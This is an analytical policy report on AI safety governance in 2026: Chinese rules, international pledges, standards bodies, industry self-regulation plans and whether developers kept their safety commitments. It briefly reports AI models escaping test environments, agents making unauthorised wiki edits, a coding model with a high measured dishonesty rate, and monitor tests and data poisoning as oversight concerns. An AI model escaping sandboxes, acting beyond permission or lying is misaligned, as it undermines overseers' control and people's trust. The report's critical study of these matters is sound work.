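China made its interim rules for generative AI binding. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. Anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must use lawful sources of training data, label generated images and video, and handle complaints. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can order corrections or suspend a service.

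The agencies revised the rules before they took effect. An April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model developer could guarantee. The final version requires effective measures to improve accuracy. Because the agencies issued the Measures themselves, they can change them without waiting for the legislature. This flexibility is a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma, although it depends on giving officials a great deal of power.

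The standards committee TC260 supplies much of the technical detail. Its 2024 requirements for generative AI services tell providers how to carry out the security assessment, and later became a national standard. They are much more precise than anything in the White House accord. For instance, when human reviewers check a model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions, they must find at least 90% acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should.

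These figures are easy to check but lenient by the standards of safety engineering, because a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. Many of the questions concern political content, beginning with material that offends "core socialist values". A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model will not help someone hack a power station.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers a wider range of dangers, including misuse of AI for weapons and loss of human control over it. The framework suggests measures for developers, service providers and users, but it is guidance, so a developer faces no penalty for ignoring it. China's rules on public content are binding, while much of its advice on the most severe risks remains voluntary, as it does in the United States.

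The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a Chinese company whose unreleased model escaped during a test. Other laws, such as those on computer crime, might still apply.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Many of the same companies signed two statements in late 2026 that required less of them. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits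 on risk.

The promise to share alerts could be the more useful of the two. Several companies' models broke out of test environments in 2026, and an early warning from one company might have led the others to check their own tests. But someone has to decide which incidents are serious, and OpenAI at first did not disclose its agents' edits to a German wiki. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets a company refuse outside testing without breaking its promise.

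The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles III convened at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. They are not strictly a government request, though the UK's AI minister attended the meeting. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, then arranged further confidential talks, and the result was ten principles, as Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*.

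The Ditchley Foundation announced the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). They call for AI that serves people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier", human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, but the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement, according to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026).

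The foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge them as a failed regulation. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers must turn them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system, and being ready to intervene. Until companies do that, nobody can use "prudence at the frontier" to predict whether they will release a particular model.

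### Comparing the requests

The table compares these instruments by who accepted them, what someone outside the company can check, and when they are due for review.

| Instrument | Who signed | What an outsider can check | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Published model reports and rewards for finding flaws, but little about security | None set; meant to last until regulation replaces them |
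| UK practices, 2023 | Nobody; companies published policies in response | Which of the nine practices a company's policy covers | No fixed date |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | G7 governments, not companies | Companies' answers to the OECD questionnaire | As needed |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Whether a framework exists and sets thresholds | No fixed date; frameworks were due by February 2025 |
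| US review framework, August 2026 | Companies at the White House meeting agreed to it | Almost nothing, because the text is secret | Unknown |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Six companies and Trump | Whether each company has an auditor and a board committee, if it discloses them | Regular meetings, with no fixed date |
| China's Interim Measures, 2023 | Nobody; they bind providers of public services | Labels and registrations; regulators can check more | No fixed date |
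| TC260 safety framework, 2024 | Nobody; it is guidance | Little, unless a developer reports how it follows the framework | Revised in 2025, with no fixed date for the next version |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside tests and incident alerts, if companies publish them | No deadline |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No list of signatories | Nothing specific | None announced |

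Most of the checks show only that a company has a document, an auditor or a committee. For example, an outsider can find out that a company published a framework after the Seoul summit, but not whether the company would stop if a model reached the framework's thresholds.

The six companies in the Joint Commitment could improve on this without waiting for Congress. At one of their regular meetings, they could agree on a common list of control tests for the auditors to run, such as checking whether monitors catch planted examples of forbidden behaviour. They could also publish a summary of each audit, including any problem the company decided not to fix, and set a date for reviewing the accord. None of this would require new science, and any company that refused would have to explain its decision.

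## What do standards bodies add, and why do their standards come late?

Under the White House accord, six companies promised to hire auditors, who need a standard to audit against. Standards bodies usually write such standards. A shared standard also lets outsiders compare companies, and lawmakers can refer to it in a law instead of listing the details. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), many people see standards as a precondition for developing and deploying frontier AI safely.

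Standards come late because they depend on broad agreement about good practice, and frontier developers are still working out what that is. Most of the finished AI standards cover how a company runs its processes. To avoid the wait, governments and companies have tried substitutes that are quicker mainly because fewer people have to agree.

### How a committee writes a standard

Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, write AI standards together in a committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to do the drafting. Employers usually pay for the experts' time. A standard normally goes through five steps:

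1. **Proposal.** Members vote for 12 weeks on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five countries must promise to supply experts.
2. **Drafting.** A working group writes the text.
3. **Committee.** Members send comments, typically over at least eight weeks, and the group revises the draft until it reaches consensus. This means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text, so it does not require unanimity.
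4. **Enquiry ballot.** National bodies vote for another 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.
5. **Final ballot.** Members have eight weeks to accept or reject the finished text, although they can skip this step if the draft needs no technical changes.

Voting and commenting on a standard take about 40 weeks, not counting the time to write it. The whole process often takes around three years, and ISO normally reviews a standard only every five years.

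The delay has some benefits. Experts from many countries can find mistakes that one company would miss, and a government can adopt the result without appearing to favour a particular firm. But consensus tends to remove whatever the members cannot agree on. If half the experts think a dangerous model should block 95% of harmful requests and the other half think 99%, the easiest text to approve requires only "appropriate" safeguards.

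Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) found this kind of abstraction in international risk standards when they compared them with companies' frameworks. Their memo, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, adds that the standards' writers did not have frontier AI in mind and that updates lag behind the technology. It recommends combining the standards' systematic approach with the companies' more specific practices.

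Some of this work has started. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) describes two ISO/IEC projects that Gealy was working on in May. One covers benchmarking and red teaming for large language models. The other, on the safety of AI models and systems, was still a preliminary work item, a stage before the formal proposal. If it takes the usual three years from there, the standard would appear in 2029.

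### What NIST and ISO ask developers to do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance without an international ballot. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

A company that plans to sell an AI agent for managing files would govern the risk by deciding who is responsible and who can stop the launch. To map the risk, staff would work out where customers will use the agent and who could suffer if it fails. They would then measure how often it deletes something it should have kept. To manage the risk, managers would decide whether to release, restrict or abandon the agent, and plan what to do after an accident.

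This is a sensible order of work, and a company that has never thought about AI risk would learn a lot from it. But NIST deliberately does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. One company could decide one wrong deletion in 1,000 tasks is too many, another could accept one in 50, and both could follow the framework.

NIST's secure-development profile for AI (July 2024) adds AI-specific advice to an older list of secure software practices. It recommends that developers protect model weights and training data from theft and tampering, record where data came from, and check it for signs of poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that teach the model to misbehave. It also recommends monitoring for attacks and having a plan for handling reported flaws. A developer that followed the profile would be harder to rob or sabotage, but its secure code could still contain a badly designed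 reward that teaches a model to cheat.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international management-system standard for AI. To follow it, a company must:

- write an AI policy and assign responsibility for it;
- assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society;
- choose safeguards, and justify leaving out any of the 38 that the standard lists;
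- audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

Unlike NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 is written as a set of requirements, so an outside body can certify that a company meets them.

### What a certificate proves

A company that wants a certificate chooses a certification body and pays it. Its auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and look for records showing that people do what the documents require. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller check every year.

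Suppose a developer's procedure requires a committee to review every model that fails more than 5% of its safety tests. The auditors pick ten such models and find minutes of a review meeting for each. This is useful evidence that the developer follows its procedure, because many companies have procedures that nobody follows. But the committee may have approved all ten models, and the tests may have missed the worst dangers. The auditors did not test the models, so their certificate does not show whether either happened.

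A certificate also covers only a stated scope, which might be one product or one part of the business. It may include the service customers buy but not internal research models.

Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and its models still escaped from test environments in 2026. This does not show that the auditors made a mistake, because a company can have a well-run process for managing risk and still configure a sandbox badly. The standard then calls for the company to find the cause and correct it.

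An outsider who wants to know whether a model is safe needs standards for testing the model itself and evaluators the developer did not pick. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, a project called Appia will turn existing international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check. That would help auditors reach the same verdict on the same evidence, but it cannot supply a threshold that experts have not yet agreed on.

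### Europe's missing standards

The EU depends on standards more than any other government does, because it designed the AI Act around them. The Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define that level. A harmonised standard is supposed to explain how to measure accuracy and what records to keep. A company may use another method, but then it is no longer presumed to comply with the Act and has to justify its method.

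In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The deadline was the end of April 2025. The quality-management standard, the only one finished so far, came out about 18 months late.

The committee could not adopt ISO's work as it stood, because ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the AI Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of people outside the organisation. Engineers whose expertise was in technical requirements such as safe voltages had to specify how an employer should check hiring software for discrimination. The text also had to satisfy the Commission, which has examined harmonised standards more strictly since the EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that they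 form part of EU law.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by letting small groups finish the most delayed drafts and allowing publication straight after a successful enquiry ballot. Skipping the separate final vote saved months but gave members one fewer chance to object. The Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late or inadequate, but in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules instead.

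Other guidance took much less time, as the table shows.

| Document | Work started | Published | Months | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST risk framework | July 2021 | January 2023 | 18 | NIST, after public comment |
| NIST secure-development profile | October 2023 | July 2024 | 9 | NIST, after public comment |
| EU Code of Practice | September 2024 | July 2025 | 10 | Independent experts, then the Commission and member states |
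| EU quality-management standard | May 2023 | October 2026 | 41 | National standards bodies, by vote |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the committees, because a company gains a legal advantage by following a harmonised standard that it does not gain by following NIST's guidance. But the difference between ten months and 41 is still large, and the Code of Practice also has legal consequences.

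### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and nobody expected standards for them by then. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice to be used until standards were ready. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers and civil society groups. The code was quicker to produce than standards, but it still missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

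The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Its signatories promise to:

- write a safety framework that defines measurable levels of risk, and keep it up to date;
- assess every such model for four dangers, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, and look for others;
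- decide in advance what risk is acceptable, and not go ahead with a model that exceeds it;
- use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available;
- protect the weights against outside criminals and disloyal staff;
- send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, and update it at least every six months for their most capable models;
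- report serious incidents quickly, within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights.

Much of this resembles the companies' own frameworks, and a signatory still sets its own level of acceptable risk. The main addition is that when a company such as OpenAI decides that a model's safeguards are sufficient, the AI Office can see the argument and ask for more evidence. Under OpenAI's own framework, no outsider has a formal role in that decision.

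The Code has a gap at the stage of development where the Hugging Face attack happened. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The chapter asks developers to consider risks throughout a model's life, including during training, but it is doubtful that this covers a research model that its developer never intends to release.

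By August 2025, about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta refused to sign the Code but must still show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, and the Commission has warned companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information. Signatories can point to the Code as evidence of compliance, and the Commission will concentrate on checking whether they keep their commitments under it. But signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the legal duties.

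The Code is likely to last well beyond the short period its drafters intended, because the Commission has not yet requested the standards that would replace it. That may be an advantage, since the AI Office expects to review the Code at least every two years, which is slow for this industry but faster than ISO's usual five-year cycle.

Other governments are starting their own projects. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, set out plans in October to work with companies on voluntary practices that could later inform formal standards. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* also lists a G7 project led by Japan, classified US benchmarking and principles from a UN panel, and calls the result a "cacophony". A developer may end up testing the same model several times in slightly different ways, which would take up evaluators'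 time without making the model safer.

### Plans for an industry standards authority

Companies proposed a different substitute in 2026, a body they would fund themselves. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers in the United States.

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The first criterion for a frontier model could be 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, until FARO or NIST wrote a better one based on what models can do. Independent directors and industry representatives would make up its board, and a federal agency would supervise FARO and could veto its rules.

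Each member would publish a safety framework and, before releasing a substantially new model, attest that it had followed the framework. An outside auditor would check this once a year. Google calls these audits "procedural". They would have the same limits as an ISO certificate until the organisation developed standards for the models themselves.

Google also wants to protect audited companies by limiting auditors to predefined sets of documents, letting companies respond to findings before the report is final, and keeping the reports confidential. Hiding details that would help an attacker is reasonable, but limiting which documents auditors can review is much harder to defend. In OpenAI's case, the important evidence was in alerts and staff messages that no model card would include.

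Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a more demanding proposal in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a standards body that would test AI models and could even coordinate a slowdown. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train for them.

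Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Trump administration was already considering a similar body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

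That plan stalled after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026).

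As of early December, the companies do not appear to have launched the authority. The White House accord, signed five days after the report, may have made the authority's role less clear, because the signers also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The authority could write the standards that the accord's auditors need, or it and the signers could produce competing ones.

### What FINRA has that the AI plans lack

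Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that makes rules, enforces them, and licenses people who sell securities. The AI proposals copy this structure, but FINRA gets its power from the law.

US law requires most brokers that do business with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading with the public. FINRA can also suspend or fine its members. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine until then. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can review its punishments, which gives a firm some protection if its competitors use the rules against it.

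| | FINRA | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by law | Yes, if they build a frontier model, but Congress would probably have to require it | Not at first; later, to release a model in the US | No legal duty |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Binding rules, but no stated penalties | Later, no US release for a model that fails | Not set out |
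| Federal supervision | SEC | An agency with a veto | Yes | None |
| Industry funding | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Not announced |

The Standards Authority therefore has the weakest powers of the four. If it expelled OpenAI for skipping a test, OpenAI could legally release the model the next day. A company that dislikes the rules can also decline to join, and careless developers have the most reason to do so.

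Congress could fix much of this by making membership compulsory and requiring an agency to approve the rules. The body may need legislation anyway to avoid competition problems, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026).

### Expertise and self-interest

The best argument for an industry body is that AI companies know the most about how frontier models work and fail. A body they funded could pay market salaries and buy enough computing power for large tests, which a government agency may struggle to do. It could also change a test in weeks.

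A body at some distance from politicians might also be more predictable. In June 2026 the US imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and Anthropic called the move excessive. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Dario Amodei, by contrast, wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, much as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

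The objection is that incumbents would write rules to suit themselves. Even if the founders chose a level of testing for good safety reasons, it could make competing much harder for smaller companies. If membership and testing cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 10%. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but someone would have to decide which models those are.

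Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying the dispute is over who writes the guardrails, not whether AI needs them. Incumbents could also choose rules that are too weak. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem by reserving a special regulator for national-security dangers and leaving most other harms to existing law. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, would give self-regulatory bodies a narrow role under public oversight.

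Meta's opposition to the proposed standards body is weak evidence that the founders want to exclude rivals, because Meta would probably have opposed a fair version as well. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Meta might reasonably fear a body that three competitors designed. But it also objects to reviews before release no matter who carries them out, as *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed, and What That Means* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) shows in its comparison of five companies. Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month.

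Meta's alternative has one advantage over the authority's reported plans. Companies would give the government models that are still being trained, along with staff to help examine them. Officials might then see a dangerous model months earlier than they would with a test tied to its release, and they might also see one that the developer never meant to sell.

The founders could answer part of the criticism in the authority's constitution. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about climate standards, asks standards bodies to publish their funding, keep industry out of choosing the non-industry representatives, and require cooling-off periods for people who move between the body and the companies. Google's paper promises independent directors but doesn't specify how many or who would appoint them. If members choose those directors, a board with six independents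 out of eleven would protect the public much less than it appears to.

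## Do developers keep their voluntary commitments?

The proposed standards authority would have no legal power, so it would rely on companies to keep their commitments. Companies have mostly kept earlier promises that suited them anyway, such as publishing what their models can do, but several have dropped or reinterpreted promises that could have delayed a model's release. Nobody can give an overall compliance rate, because outsiders cannot check many of the promises.

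A commitment can fail in four ways, which need different remedies:

- The company breaks it, by doing what the text forbids or failing to do what it requires.
- The company reinterprets it, so that it no longer covers the case at hand.
- The company rewrites it before it binds, meaning before the promised action falls due.
- The commitment is too vague to break, because no conduct would clearly violate it.

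### Scoring the White House commitments

The most careful study of compliance covers the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They scored all 16 signers on what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

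The average score was 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%). Apple, which did not sign until July 2024, scored lowest, with four (13.3%). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so the extra two months probably explain little of the gap. Some later signers hardly develop models, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better.

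Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right because no company met more than two of the three indicators. The five companies that scored above zero could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

High scores can mislead too. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92.2%, partly because companies that make neither received full marks. Another commitment was simply to "protecting children", which is too vague to break. Meta earned the point for it by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

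### What a low score means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfill the other seven privately and still score badly.

How much a zero reveals depends on whether a company that complied would have published the fact. Let *c* be the share of companies that comply and *d* the chance that a complying company publishes proof. If companies that do not comply always score zero, the chance that a company with a zero complied anyway is

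*c*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *cd*).

Suppose 60% of companies comply with a commitment, and a company scores zero if it publishes no proof. If 90% of the compliant companies publish proof, a company that scores zero has a 13% chance of having complied. If 30% of them publish proof, the chance is 51%.

A company that secures its model weights well would probably still disclose little about how, because a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. A company that rewards people for reporting flaws has to publicise the reward for it to work. Companies averaged 34.4% on the commitment to offer rewards and eight scored zero, which is much stronger evidence of failure than the lower score on weights.

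Companies' own claims of compliance are not enough to show that they kept their commitments. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues had already counted those documents toward the commitment on public reporting. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

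The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that signers of future commitments publish a report, for example after six months, on what they did to meet each one.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, takes a broader approach. Its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public sources, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside reviewers graded the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

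| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The letters exaggerate some differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D− by 0.05.

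These grades cover safety practice in general, so an F does not show that a company broke a promise. But the Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous levels. Some now make the promise depend on what competitors do. Most of these companies changed the promise before it had ever required them to pause.

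The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the Index's indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing about policy. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need.

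The finding about pause promises depends much less on the reviewers' sympathies, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Mistral's complaint also does not explain why it had not published a safety framework. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had both promised in Seoul to publish one by February 2025, and the Index found none from either company 16 months after the deadline. By METR's count in December 2025, 20 companies had made the Seoul commitments but only 12 had published a safety policy, so at least eight had broken the promise. This is better evidence of non-compliance than most of the White House scores, because outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework.

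### OpenAI's rule on internal use

Averages reveal little about what companies do when a promise conflicts with a launch. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for such cases by tracking companies' safety policies and comparing them with what the companies do. Because it looks for failures, its cases cannot show how often companies keep their promises.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first with a High rating for hacking. That rating requires safeguards "against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

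OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report its framework describes. The company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law and that its tests and experts had found no such autonomy.

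The framework's wording favours the critics' reading. OpenAI lists each risk beside the safeguards it requires. Long-range autonomy appears in the description of one of the hacking risks, but it is not a condition of the safeguard requirement. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode's founder also sat on the panel for the AI Safety Index, so these critics are not entirely independent of one another. However, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave the same interpretation in 2025, before the dispute began, although it added "probably".

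OpenAI also used different standards of proof for hacking and long-range autonomy. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule out that the model was that capable. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on substitute tests and decided that the safeguards for that ability were unnecessary. US government testers had found that the model kept making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's decision, although it falls short of long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, which includes manipulating people when necessary.

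OpenAI reinterpreted this commitment. It may have intended the narrower rule all along, but it said so only when it released a model that the broader rule would have covered. After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's case is simpler. On 20 August 2025, in its Risk Management Framework, xAI (2025) set a condition for deploying a model: a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

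Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which the company released anyway. The card argues that the result was not a serious concern because xAI did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It adds that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking.

AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the condition had no exception for coding models. Drew also reported the release as a violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. In the Midas Project's account of its cases, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher adds that loss of control may be a greater danger with agents than with chatbots. AI Lab Watch noted that xAI had not replied, so xAI's only known defence is in the card.

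xAI broke this commitment. The breach may not have been very dangerous, since AI Lab Watch itself thinks that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". But that is a reason to choose a better test before making the promise, or to announce a change to it, and xAI did neither before the release.

Outsiders could detect xAI's breach only because the company had published both an exact limit and the result that exceeded it. A company that promised only to release "suitably honest" models would have looked better with the same score. Counts of broken promises therefore tend to penalise companies that make precise commitments.

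A precise limit can also encourage a company to aim just below it. Gallagher reports that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49%. If a test has 1,000 independent questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 49% is weak evidence that a model's true rate is below the limit.

### Google's unpublished evaluations

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, as quoted by Gallagher, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

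The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any evaluations of its Deep Think update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests confirming that the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had run on that model from the start. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

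The suspicion is reasonable, but the timing does not prove it. Even if it were true, it would not prove a breach, because the quoted promise is to evaluate the model, and Google says it did. An improvement from 31% to 85% is surely "material", so the promise clearly enough applied in this case, but it is too vague about what Google must then do. A thorough study or a single afternoon's tests could satisfy it, and an outsider who sees neither cannot show that Google broke it. Requiring Google to publish a summary of its evaluation before release would have settled most of the dispute.

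### Anthropic's two frameworks

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic had supported the bill and already had a detailed framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. But just before the law took effect in January 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

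Gallagher accuses Anthropic of treating the law "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments". She reports no reply from Anthropic about the two documents. The company had defended removing the promise mainly by pointing to its competitors.

This commitment failed because Anthropic rewrote it, withdrawing the promise before it required a pause. The company therefore did not break the promise, and an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework.

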